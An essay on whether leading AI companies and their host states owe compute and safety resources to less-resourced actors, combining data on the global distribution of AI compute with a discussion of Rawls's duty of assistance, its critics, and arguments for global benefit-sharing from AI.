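# Sharing safety resources and computing power with less-resourced AI actors

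## What could be shared, and how unequal the actors are

A few companies, most of them American, own most of the computing power behind modern AI. One question in AI governance is whether those companies, or the states that host them, owe a share of it to anyone else. Political philosophers have long debated the more general question of what rich societies owe to poor ones, and at what point they have given enough.

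The gap is clearest in spending. America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced AI models, at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The first figure is about 67,000 times the second, but the companies are buying machines to run a business and CAISI has no AI to sell, so a single training run is a fairer comparison. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) puts Google's computing cost for training one model, Gemini Ultra, at $191 million. That would fund CAISI for nineteen years at the 2026 maximum, and Gemini Ultra is now several generations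 old.

### Compute and safety resources

Compute is the computing power used to train, run and test AI systems. It can be measured in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or arithmetic operations. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Safety resources are whatever an actor needs to keep its AI from causing serious harm: safety methods, evaluation tools, skilled staff, security, access to models, money, and the compute used for all of these. An actor is any company, state, public body or research group that develops, deploys, tests or defends against AI. A less-resourced actor has far less compute, money or expertise than the leading developers and their host states.

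Some of these resources are rival goods, meaning that one user's use leaves less for others. A laboratory with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours a day. If it lends 100 of the chips to an outside tester, it has 21,600 left for its own work. Staff time and money are also rival. Published safety methods and evaluation code (software that puts a model through a set of tests and scores the answers) are not, because a thousand laboratories can use copies without leaving the author with any less.

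Sharing non-rival goods also raises hard questions, because using them can take chips and staff. Running evaluation code takes chips, and interpreting the scores takes trained people, so an actor with neither gains little from downloading the code. Access to a model is a mixed case, because copying its weights (the numbers that training produces) takes almost no resources and leaves the original intact, but answering each question uses chip time.

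A good is positional when its value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. A lead in chips is partly positional, because some of its commercial and military value comes from rivals having fewer. A technique that stops a model from leaking private data is much less positional. A company can therefore have a reason to refuse to share something that would cost it almost nothing to give, if sharing it would narrow the company's lead.

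### Who might receive help

Weaker developers, which can be large companies, train their own models with less money and fewer chips than the leaders. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Such developers may also lack a good set of safety tests or an experienced security team, and a rival can supply either without sharing its chips.

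Safety researchers at universities, non-profits and public institutes mostly do not train large models, so they need access to other people's models and enough compute to study them. Since 2024 the United States has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offers academics shared computing power, data and tools. In June 2026 a House committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to write the program into law. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

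Defenders of software and infrastructure, such as hospitals and electricity grids, have a different problem. They need to find and repair weak points before an attacker with a capable model finds them. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), in October 2026 the British government put £70 million into a centre that will use AI tools to search critical infrastructure and the wider economy for such weaknesses, and £60 million into a "National Cyber Shield".

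People in poorer countries often lack even internet access, let alone chips, and a clinic without a connection gains little from free use of a frontier model. Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 percent of the population was online in 2023.

These groups overlap. A university in Nairobi may be both an outside researcher and a poorer country's best hope of building a model in its own languages. What it should get depends on which role the donor has in mind.

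### Three ways of sharing

Dennis and colleagues' report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers benefit sharing, meaning attempts to bring the economic and social gains from AI to more countries, and sooner. They sort the options by stage of production: sharing what goes into an AI system, the system itself, or the money it generates.

Sharing development resources means passing on compute, skilled people, data or knowledge of how to train models. States could jointly fund a pool of compute, as European governments fund the particle physics laboratory CERN, and admit users by agreed criteria. Compute is well suited to sharing because recipients can use it for many purposes and a cloud provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access at will. The power to withdraw access protects the giver if something goes wrong, but it also leaves the recipient dependent,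 and Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing. They also observe that existing public pools, in the United States, Britain and the European Union, are mostly in high-income countries, and so may narrow the gap within countries while widening it between them.

Sharing access lets more people use the chips and the model without moving them. In a summary of the report under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest regional pricing, with companies charging less for the same model in lower-income countries. Sharing financial proceeds transfers money instead. A company might promise to give away its profits above some threshold, or money raised through a bond might be used to buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends out internationally. Other proposals would distribute the money through a global fund, in some versions under the United Nations.

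The option that looks best depends on the aim. Money gives recipients the most freedom, but it may leave them with no part in building the technology. Chips and expertise let them help build it, but also spread the means of building something dangerous. Access is probably the easiest to arrange, though a company that sells cheap access keeps control of what it sells.

The scheme focuses mainly on economic benefits, and safety resources fit it only roughly. Evaluation code counts as a development resource, early use of a new model by network defenders counts as access, and a research grant from company profits counts as proceeds. Other help is harder to classify. A public institute might examine another organisation's model and give it a list of flaws, which may be among the most useful things one actor can do for another on safety. The nearest heading is skilled people, but no skilled person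 has moved and the recipient has not learnt a skill.

### How unequal the actors are

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but far fewer countries host the hardware. University of Oxford researchers found cloud data centres with AI chips in 32 countries, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* puts the Oxford count at 33 countries and reports that only 24 of them have compute suitable for training advanced models.

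The count covers only the public cloud services of nine companies from the United States, China and Europe, across 225 cloud regions, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. It excludes national supercomputers, university clusters and other firms' private data centres, so a country missing from the list may still have useful machines. Being on the list also does not mean that a country controls the computing power within its borders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building them at home does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign entities run them.

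Published figures for the American share of compute agree fairly well, at around three-quarters. Figures for China's share range from 5 to 18 percent, mostly because the compilers count different things. The customs-based figures come from Epoch AI's October 2026 release. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news site's report on that release, adds the share by number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* groups compute by owner instead of location, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the dataset behind an older measure, based on known computing clusters.

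| Measure | United States | China | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | Computing power by the country where the chips end up, including chips that China makes | Who owns or rents the chips |
| Chips by number (何) | no figure | about 18% | Every AI chip as one unit | Differences in speed |
| Compute owned at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI; Epoch AI) | 71% for five companies alone | just over 5% | Computing power of leading chips by the buyer's identity | Smuggled chips |
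| Known AI clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | Performance of clusters that researchers could identify | Most of the world's AI clusters |

China has 18 percent of the chips but 10 percent of the computing power because its buyers rely more on slower chips, partly as a result of US export controls. Smuggling explains part of the gap between the 10 percent and 5 percent figures. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's computing power. Including those chips would raise the 5 percent figure to about 8 percent. None of the four measures counts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad as part of China's share.

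The cluster data deserve the least weight because they cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The compilers believe the split between countries is broadly representative, but Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound. Still, the later customs data, which come from a quite different method, show nearly the same American share. New purchases are raising that share further. According to 何, the United States accounted for 78 percent of the compute bought in the first half of 2026.

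An actor with a tenth of the compute does not necessarily have a tenth of the capability. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent Chinese models with openly available weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Compute shares are therefore better evidence of which actors could give resources than of how far behind the others are in capability.

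By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies held another 5 percent. That leaves an upper limit of about 24 percent for universities, but their share must be much smaller because the remainder also includes all other companies and governments. The limit is approximate because the data cover chips from five manufacturers and miss some owners.

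The five companies also rent out much of the compute they own, and Epoch AI has argued that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories. If so, cloud companies deserve at least as much attention as leading AI developers from anyone looking for chip-hours to share.

The clearest figures for poorer countries come from the World Bank. In June 2025, high-income countries hosted 86 percent of the world's top 500 high-performance computers and 97 percent of those machines' capacity. Middle-income countries other than China and India hosted 3 percent of the machines and 1 percent of the capacity, though they have 48 percent of the world's population. The ranking covers only the 500 largest systems whose owners have entered them, so it doesn't count smaller machines or time rented in the cloud, which is how most people in those countries would get access to AI compute if they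 had any.

Public spending on AI safety does not match where computing power is located. The United States hosts most of the compute, but Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer also reports that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute a further £120 million, or $161 million in the conversion given by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That figure is an announced total rather than a yearly budget, so it is not directly comparable with CAISI's $10 million.

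How much funding CAISI needs is disputed. A second bill of Obernolte's, which the same House committee advanced in June 2026, would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say how much the job required. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much stronger centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, after set-up costs of $155 million to $275 million. All these figures are for public testing bodies and exclude company safety teams, which may be larger, and any model access or staff time that developers provide to institutes for free.

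### When a duty to help would end

Suppose a strong swimmer agrees to teach a neighbour's child. If the swimmer promises to teach until the child can swim two lengths alone, the duty is bounded, because the swimmer has done enough once the child can do that. If the swimmer must continue for as long as anyone else at the pool is faster than the child, or for as long as another lesson would do some good, the duty is open-ended.

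Either could be a duty of assistance, which is a duty to help others because they lack something they need, whether or not the helper caused the lack. The best-known version of the view that this duty has a limit comes from the philosopher John Rawls. He held that one people's duty to assist another ends once the recipient can run its own affairs justly.

A cut-off point can be fixed or moving. Swimming two lengths is an absolute target because it depends only on what the child can do. Finishing within ten seconds of the club's best swimmer is a relative target, which shifts whenever the best swimmer improves. In AI, relative targets can move fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in world AI compute at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an actor with a tenth of a leader's chips that bought no more would have about 3 percent as many as the leader a year later,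 if the leader only kept pace with the world. A duty with a relative target may therefore never end, even though it has a stated end point. Defenders don't fit neatly into either category. A hospital needs only to stay secure, however far ahead the leading developers are, but staying secure takes more as attackers get better tools.

Any case of sharing can be described by who gives, what they give, to whom, on what condition, and until when. For Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, the givers are OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside the state. The companies give credits, or prepaid use of their models, worth up to £200 million. The recipient is a public laboratory in a rich country, and the credits are tied to its work on detecting and tracking biological threats. HM Treasury defines the end point as a maximum sum and does not say how much access would be enough for the laboratory.

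## Rawls's duty of assistance and its critics

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that a society may let some citizens become richer than others only if this works to the greatest benefit of the worst off, a rule he called the difference principle. Several of his readers wanted to apply the rule to the whole world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls rejected this and proposed a limited duty of assistance instead.

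Rawls reached both views by the same kind of thought experiment. For a single country, he asked which rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in it. For the world, he imagined representatives of peoples who do not know how large, rich or powerful their own people is. He thought they would agree on eight principles, none of which limits how much richer one people may become than another. Most are familiar from international law, such as keeping treaties and staying out of one another's affairs. The eighth is a duty to help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. Rawls added this duty late. Kamminga (2018), in *The Internal-Rawlsian Unsustainability of Rawls's Duty of Assistance*, notes that a 1993 essay by Rawls listed only seven principles and left the duty for a separate discussion of unfavourable conditions.

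### Well-ordered and burdened societies

Rawls holds that whether a society needs help depends on its institutions, not its income. He calls a society well-ordered if it is liberal or decent. A liberal society is a constitutional democracy. A decent society is not one, but it respects human rights, leaves its neighbours in peace and consults its members, through groups that represent them, before making political decisions. Rawls's example of a decent society is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country.

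A burdened society lacks the political traditions, skilled people, know-how and, often, the material resources and technology it would need to become well-ordered. Rawls distinguishes burdened societies, which are not aggressive, from outlaw states, which go to war when they think it will serve their interests. In *Rawls' Duty of Assistance*, Maffettone (2017) describes outlaw states as unwilling to follow the rules and burdened societies as unable to. A burdened society need not be poor. For example, an oil exporter without working courts could be burdened, while a poor farming country with honest officials and secure rights could be well-ordered and would then have no claim to assistance.

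The first of Rawls's three guidelines for carrying out the duty is that a well-ordered society need not be wealthy, so the aim of assistance is not to make the recipient rich. He compares assistance with saving for later generations. Each generation should save enough capital for its successors to live under just institutions. Once those institutions exist, net saving can fall to zero and the society need only maintain what it has. It may continue to grow richer, but justice no longer requires this. Rawls credits the idea to John Stuart Mill, who saw saving as a means to a just society rather than something to pursue forever.

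The comparison with saving for later generations explains why a duty of assistance would stop. Kamminga argues that it doesn't explain why the duty exists, since a people saves for its own descendants but assists strangers, whom Rawls regards as responsible for themselves. Some defenders of Rawls treat the duty as insurance. They reason that a natural catastrophe could wreck any people's institutions, so representatives who don't know their people's fortunes would want help to be available. Maffettone accepts that this argument is a poor fit for societies that have been burdened from the start.

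The second guideline is that a society's political culture matters more than its resources. By political culture Rawls means the traditions and civic virtues that support its institutions, along with its members' honesty, industry and capacity for innovation. His examples are Japan, which has done very well with few natural resources, and Argentina, which has had serious difficulties despite having many. He conjectures that, apart from marginal cases, no society is so short of resources that it could not become well-ordered under reasonable government.

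Rawls also draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who studied four famines: Bengal in 1943, Ethiopia in 1972-74, the Sahel in 1972-73 and Bangladesh in 1974. A decent government could have prevented each famine, despite any fall in food production, by distributing the available food properly. Rawls's other example is the Indian state of Kerala, which widened women's access to politics, education and property in the late 1970s. Between 1979 and 1991, its fertility rate fell from 3.0 to 1.8 children per woman, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0 under harsh restrictions on family size. These cases are good evidence that government matters a great deal, but weaker evidence about culture, because Japan and Argentina differ in many other ways too.

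If culture matters most, money alone will not do much. Rawls says funds are often essential but "throwing funds" at a burdened society is usually undesirable, and he rules out force. That leaves advice, pressure over human rights, and conditions attached to aid. A donor may insist, for example, that any group representing women's basic interests has a majority of women. Rawls admits there is no easy recipe for changing another society's political culture.

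Under the third guideline, assistance is meant to help a society become able to manage its own affairs reasonably and rationally. This target is absolute, so the duty ends once the society reaches it, even if it is still relatively poor. Donors should avoid paternalism, since the purpose is to make the recipient free and equal.

### Two pairs of countries

Rawls argues for a cut-off point mainly through two hypothetical cases. In the first, two liberal or decent countries have equal wealth and populations of the same size. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers to keep a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later, the first country is twice as wealthy as the other. Rawls asks whether it should now pay the poorer country.

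A modest difference in growth is enough to create the gap. If both countries start with 100 units of wealth and only the industrial country's grows, by 2 percent a year, then after 35 years it has 200 and the pastoral country still has 100. A principle of equal wealth would move 50 units and leave both with 150. A year later, if both carried on as before, the industrial country would have 153 and would have to pay another 1.5, and the payments would continue indefinitely. A global difference principle might take less, because heavy taxes could discourage saving and leave less to share, but the payments would still continue for as long as they could raise the position of the worst off.

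In the second story, both countries begin with fast population growth, and both secure equal justice for women. In the first country, women flourish in politics and business, the population gradually stops growing, and wealth rises. In the other, women's religious and social values favour larger families, and the population keeps growing quickly. The first country again ends up twice as wealthy.

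Rawls finds a permanent transfer unacceptable in both stories because the poorer country's position results from its own choices. A tax would make the richer country pay for those choices with wealth it gained by saving, and would treat the poorer country as though it could not be held responsible for its decisions. The duty of assistance would require no tax, because both countries were already well-ordered at the start of each story.

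That verdict is hard to resist, but it depends on two assumptions in Rawls's examples. The first is that the countries start as equals. If the industrial country had begun with twice the wealth, or had taken its best land from the other by force, their choices alone would not explain the later gap. The second is that both countries choose freely. In a footnote, Rawls assumes that neither religion nor social position coerces the women with larger families, and he concedes that the point needs more discussion than he can give it.

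The stories also leave out any harmful dealings between the two countries, although Rawls never lists this as an assumption. The industrial country doesn't pollute the pastoral country's rivers, bribe its ministers or write the rules for its wool exports. If it did, the pastoral country would be poorer than its own choices had made it, and a payment to it might be compensation.

Rawls also assumes that a society is a moral agent, with interests of its own and responsibility for its conduct over time, as the political theorist Charles Beitz observes in *Rawls's Law of peoples* (2000). But many of the people living in the pastoral country "some decades later" were not born when it made its choice.

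So the stories refute the principle that any gap in wealth calls for a transfer, whatever its cause, but a gap with a different history may still call for one.

Rawls accepted that inequality can be bad for other reasons, and he considered three. First, it may accompany hardship among the poor, but he thought that what matters there is whether they have enough, and assistance deals with that. Second, it may lead the citizens of poorer countries to feel inferior. Rawls replied that such feelings are unjustified once every people has a decent government of its own, and that a people that wants more wealth can save or borrow. Third, it may make dealings between peoples unfair. He conceded more on this point, saying that if cooperative organisations have unjustified effects on distribution, their members must correct them. Much of the later criticism concerns how large that correction would have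 to be.

### The case for a global principle

Beitz had already proposed two principles in 1979. The first applies even if countries never trade. Countries do nothing to deserve having many or few natural resources, so those with plenty should share enough for every society to have a fair chance of supporting just institutions and meeting basic needs. The second is a global version of Rawls's difference principle and applies when countries trade. The world economy is then a scheme of cooperation, much like a national economy, so its rules should work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off people anywhere.

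Thomas Pogge, who also started from Rawls's theory, reached a similar conclusion by considering the circumstances of birth. Rawls had argued that nobody deserves to be born into a rich family, so a just society cannot simply let birth settle people's prospects. Pogge thought the same must hold for being born in a rich country. In a 1989 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes, he calls nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race, gender or social class.

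Rawls responded briefly to Beitz's first principle, arguing that if political culture decides how a country fares, the uneven spread of resources "causes no difficulty". He used the example of the two pairs of countries to argue against the second, the global difference principle. The example is a less direct reply than it looks, because Beitz's principle depends on economic ties and the countries Rawls describes have none. Rawls could add trade to the example, but he would then have to say that the trade was fair, and whether trade between rich and poor countries is fair is part of what the two sides dispute.

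Other philosophers have defended Rawls by denying that trade creates the kind of relationship that gives rise to strong duties of equality. Brian Barry pointed out that people have traded pottery and weapons since prehistoric times without forming a cooperative enterprise with their trading partners. Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel argue that these duties come from coercion. A state makes its citizens obey its property and tax laws, so it owes them a justification for the distribution of wealth that results. A Canadian may do most of her business with Americans, but she is not subject to American law in the way Americans are.

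Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel reply that the world economy is coercive too. A country can in theory leave the World Trade Organization, but it would lose access to world markets, so they think staying is hardly a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute is still open and now concerns whether different kinds of coercion call for different kinds of justification. The two sides disagree about whether rich countries owe anything more once everyone lives in a well-ordered society, but neither uses the dispute to deny that rich countries should help people in extreme need.

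Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, also estimated the cost of a modest global principle. Each people would keep control of the resources in its territory but pay a tax on what it extracted. The money would go towards the basic needs, education and opportunities of the world's poor. He capped the revenue at 1 percent of world output, then about $270 billion a year. A tax of $2 a barrel on crude oil would have raised about a sixth of that and added roughly five cents to the price of a gallon of petrol.

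Pogge then asked whether Rawls's own representatives would vote for the tax. They don't know whether their people is rich or poor, but they should see that the money would help a poor people more than losing it would hurt a rich one. If they care even slightly about living standards, they should prefer a world with the tax. Rawls avoids this result by stipulating that a people has an interest in keeping its just institutions and its independence, but no interest in being richer than these require. Pogge objects that just institutions are valuable because of what they do for the people living under them. It would be odd to care about a country's courts for its citizens' sake but not care whether those citizens are poor.

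Rawls intends that indifference. He imagines two perfectly just societies, one of which has a poorer worst-off person than the other, and supposes that a transfer could help that person without making either society less just. A cosmopolitan, whose ultimate concern is the well-being of individuals, has a reason to make the transfer. Rawls says his own theory is indifferent to whether it is made. Many people will find this harder to accept than his verdict on the pastoral country, because the worst-off person may not have made any choice that left them poorer.

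Rawls and Pogge disagreed less about the cut-off than this suggests. Pogge later proposed a levy on resources that also had a target, and told Rawls so. Rawls replied that an egalitarian principle with a target might differ from the duty of assistance mainly in practical matters of taxation and administration.

### Whether the rich help to impose the poverty

The word "assistance" suggests a bystander who comes across someone in trouble. In *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, Pogge (2004) rejects this picture of rich countries and calls it a serious and costly error to discuss what they owe mainly as a question of how much to give away. If a factory has poisoned a village's well, its owner can't settle the matter by paying for some of the villagers' medicine and calling it generosity.

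*The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice* (Pogge, 2004) describes a hypothetical world that already meets Rawls's standards. Every society is liberal or decent, and the rich ones help whenever poverty threatens another society's institutions. Fifteen percent of people live in rich countries with an average income of $30,000, and the rest live in poor countries with an average of $1,200. The rich countries therefore control 82 percent of world output, which gives them far more bargaining power when governments negotiate over trade, patents or loans. They use that power to obtain favourable terms, which make them richer still and the next round of talks even more lopsided. The duty of assistance does nothing to stop this, because it guarantees only a minimum.

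He adds that something similar happened in the real world. Between 1975 and 1997, according to the United Nations Development Programme, real income per head rose by 53 percent in industrialised countries and fell by 15 percent in the poorest ones. The figures do not show how much of this divergence was due to trade rules and how much to wars, bad governments or other causes.

Rawls thinks the pastoral country should live with the consequences of its decision, but Pogge points out that international rules partly determine those consequences. He compares a society that permits debt bondage with one that guarantees every child a school place. The same foolish decision by a parent can put a child to work at a loom in the first and leave the child's prospects almost intact in the second. Similarly, a country that saves little will end up worse off if stronger countries have shaped the markets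 it sells in. Nobody can say how much harm its choice itself did without first saying which rules were fair.

Pogge also thinks it isn't obvious that a country should bear the whole cost of its decisions, even under fair rules. Later generations had no part in those decisions, and in a decent but undemocratic society, neither did many adults. Luck also affects how such decisions turn out. National laws soften the results of people's own mistakes, for example through bankruptcy or tax relief on medical bills. Rawls would answer that a dissatisfied people can change course and start saving, but this works better for a democracy than for someone at the bottom of a hierarchy. Pogge does agree that a self-governing people should bear a disproportionate share of the costs of its decisions.

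Pogge also rejects Rawls's evidence for the importance of political culture. Some poor countries have grown quickly while others have stagnated, and Rawls takes this as a sign that the causes are domestic. Pogge replies that his students differ greatly in how much they learn, but it doesn't follow that the quality of his teaching makes no difference. Pogge (1996), in *The bounds of nationalism*, had earlier named this mistake "explanatory nationalism". Foreigners also help to shape domestic institutions. For years companies could deduct from their taxes the bribes they paid to officials in developing countries, which made corruption there more profitable.

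Maffettone replies that Rawls's duty of assistance does not depend on the claim that poverty has purely domestic causes. He distinguishes the strong thesis that domestic institutions fully determine how rich a country becomes from the weak thesis that a country's initial economic endowment makes no difference to whether it can become well-ordered. Rawls sometimes writes as though he believed the strong thesis, but he needs only the weak one because his duty is about institutions. Maffettone adds that Rawls was describing an ideal world in which most societies already follow fair rules, so present-day trade is not evidence against his claim. If every large market refused goods made with child labour, or oil sold by murderous regimes, many of the harms Pogge describes would shrink.

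This answers the charge that Rawls blamed the poor for their poverty, but if the two pairs of countries belong to an ideal world, they don't show whether the gaps between real countries are just. Rawls himself says that a global principle has an understandable appeal in the world as it is, with its "extreme injustices", and that he doubts it only as a permanent rule for a world where every society is well-ordered. His argument is open to Pogge's criticism even in the ideal world, since Pogge's model is set there. Rawls says that peoples would agree on fair standards of trade and correct unjustified effects. Pogge asks how they would judge whether an effect is unjustified, and Rawls does not provide a measure.

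Some sympathetic readers of Rawls, among them David Reidy and Rex Martin, would add a separate duty to put right past wrongs such as colonialism. Kamminga thinks Rawls confused the two duties when he let the duty of assistance cover the unfair effects of cooperation. It matters which duty a donor has, because the duties end at different points. Assistance ends when the recipient can run its own affairs. Compensation ends when the donor has made good the harm, which may be long before or long after that. A duty not to impose unfair rules, like the duty not to steal, never ends.

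### A higher cut-off

Like Rawls, Tasioulas (2005), in *Global justice without end?*, prefers a duty with a target and a cut-off point to a principle of global distribution, but he thinks Rawls's target requires too little of rich societies. A burdened society can reach it by becoming decent, and on Rawls's definition a decent society has to secure only its people's subsistence. Tasioulas would continue the help until the society respects a right to an adequate standard of living.

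Tasioulas traces the low target to a mistake about human rights. In Rawls's theory, violations of these rights can justify outside intervention, in grave cases by force. That is a good reason to keep the list of rights short, since few people would support invading a country because its clinics were poor. But Rawls also uses the short list to define a decent society, and so to decide when help may stop. Tasioulas argues that when to intervene and when to stop helping are separate questions. Poor clinics, for example, can be a reason to send medical aid even though they don't justify an invasion.

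Rawls has a partial reply. Outsiders should respect a decent society and let it find its own way, and continued help, particularly with conditions attached, could become a way of managing its affairs. This is a reason for donors to be careful about how they help, but a much weaker reason to stop, because the recipient could always decline. Rawls also allowed that people might disagree about when a society can stand on its own, and insisted only that there is such a point. On that reading, Tasioulas keeps Rawls's theory and corrects only where the cutoff falls.

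A target above subsistence is more likely to shift, because what counts as adequate housing or schooling tends to rise as the world gets richer. The target stays absolute if a donor defines "adequate" by a list of things a person can do, such as read, see a doctor and eat properly. If the donor instead uses what is normal in rich countries, the target becomes relative and the duty may go on indefinitely.

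### Whether the duty asks too much

Most critics say that Rawls asks too little of rich societies, but Maffettone argues that he asks too much. If a country's fate depends on its political culture, and well-ordered peoples must help every burdened society become well-ordered, then they must change political cultures across whole continents, which is more than most supporters of global redistribution would demand.

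He thinks the duty raises problems of resources, knowledge and paternalism. A just society may need little wealth to run, but changing an unjust or chaotic one can be very expensive, and nothing in Rawls's theory ensures that the well-ordered peoples will be rich enough to pay for it. Even a rich donor may not know what to do. Outsiders can fairly easily see that countries where women have few rights also tend to have other problems, but it is much harder to say how they could change the customs behind this. The donor also has to choose what kind of institutions to encourage. It can tell the recipient that becoming liberal isn't required, but it can't promise to support any institutions the recipient likes, because the existing ones are the reason for helping.

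One response is to read the duty as a duty to give advice, with some money to help put it into practice, so that the recipient is free to refuse. Maffettone thinks this makes the duty easy to perform and nearly useless. A burdened society is one whose institutions do not work well, and the weaker they are, the less use it can make of advice. It may also not agree that it has a problem.

He proposes two stages instead. While a society fails to fulfil its people's basic human rights, other peoples have a strict duty to see that those rights are met, whether or not the society consents. Afterwards they have a looser duty to offer advice, resources and incentives until the society becomes well-ordered. The first stage should cost less than rebuilding a political culture, and it needs less information, because outsiders can more easily tell whether people are starving than whether they freely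 support their institutions. It might also attract more support from voters in donor countries, who can recognise hunger even in a distant society with which they may feel little connection.

This division of the duty would give donors a definite first task. But it may save less effort than Maffettone hopes, since he accepts in a footnote that fulfilling human rights takes a great deal of institutional capacity, which a burdened society may lack. A donor can vaccinate children for a year with money and visiting nurses, but keeping vaccinations going for twenty years takes a health ministry, tax collectors to fund it and honest officials, so the donor would soon have to return to building institutions.

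The stages also raise the question of how to define a burdened society. *Burdened societies* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, defines such societies as those without the means to fulfil their citizens' human rights. By that definition, a society might stop being burdened at the end of Maffettone's first stage. For Rawls, it would also have to give its members a real part in political decisions. He calls a society that honours human rights but denies its members that part a benevolent absolutism, and does not count it as well-ordered. A donor that adopted the entry's narrower definition could stop assisting much earlier, and would leave the recipient's political institutions largely unchanged.

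## The argument that everyone has a claim to benefit from AI

Rawls and his critics ask what rich societies owe poor ones, whatever form the wealth takes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) focus on technology. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, they argue that everyone "has a claim to benefit materially from" the invention and use of advanced technologies, a thesis they call the Central Claim. Both work at Google DeepMind, which would have substantial obligations if they are right, but the views in the paper are their own.

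The argument opens with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors got forceps only after Jan Palfijn, who had independently invented a similar device, showed it in public in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the three-point seat belt, and the company let every other manufacturer use the patent for free. The belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

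The Central Claim covers everyone, including people who did nothing to help build the technology. Each person must be in a position to enjoy the benefit, so a free medical chatbot doesn't count for someone without a phone. The claim is about "advanced" technologies, meaning those that could change many areas of life and do enormous good. It might not apply to AI if AI turned out to be less important than that.

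The Central Claim doesn't give anyone a say in how AI is governed or a right to have its risks controlled. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably have such rights too, but would defend them separately. The claim also doesn't favour any method of sharing. Sales at low enough prices could satisfy it, and so could subsidised access or a share of the profits. It allows inventors to receive more than others but rules out a right to keep all the benefit. The claim is also only *pro tanto*, meaning that other moral reasons could outweigh it in a particular case.

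### Human rights and capability thresholds

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. In *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) trace the same right to Article 15 of the 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. They describe it as well established, unlike the broader right to development that the UN declared in 1986.

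Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their argument on a shorter list of rights, such as those to food, health, shelter and basic education. They hold that if a technology is the only way to secure one of these for someone, that person has a claim to the technology that overrides the owner's right to exclusive control. The clearest case is a drug that can stop an epidemic.

They concede that AI is rarely the only way to secure anything yet, so they loosen the condition to require only that a technology be the best feasible way of meeting a need. Their precedent is mobile phones, which have improved trade, schooling and public health in low-income countries without the conditions and delays that often come with foreign aid. The looser test is reasonable, but it has to be applied to each use of AI separately. A district with no nurses may need nurses more than it needs software for diagnosing patients.

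Human rights are traditionally the responsibility of states, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when a state fails its people, the duty passes to others who are able to help. They add that a company with the right technology may be especially able to do so.

They accept that this first argument supports no further claim once everyone's basic needs are met. But they think the rights can expand to cover more. Nobody had a claim to antibiotics in 1900, because they didn't exist, but a child with pneumonia has a claim to them today. If AI makes much better health care easy to provide, people may become entitled to that as well. The cut-off then moves with what technology makes possible, but it moves more slowly and is easier to meet than a standard of matching whatever the richest countries have.

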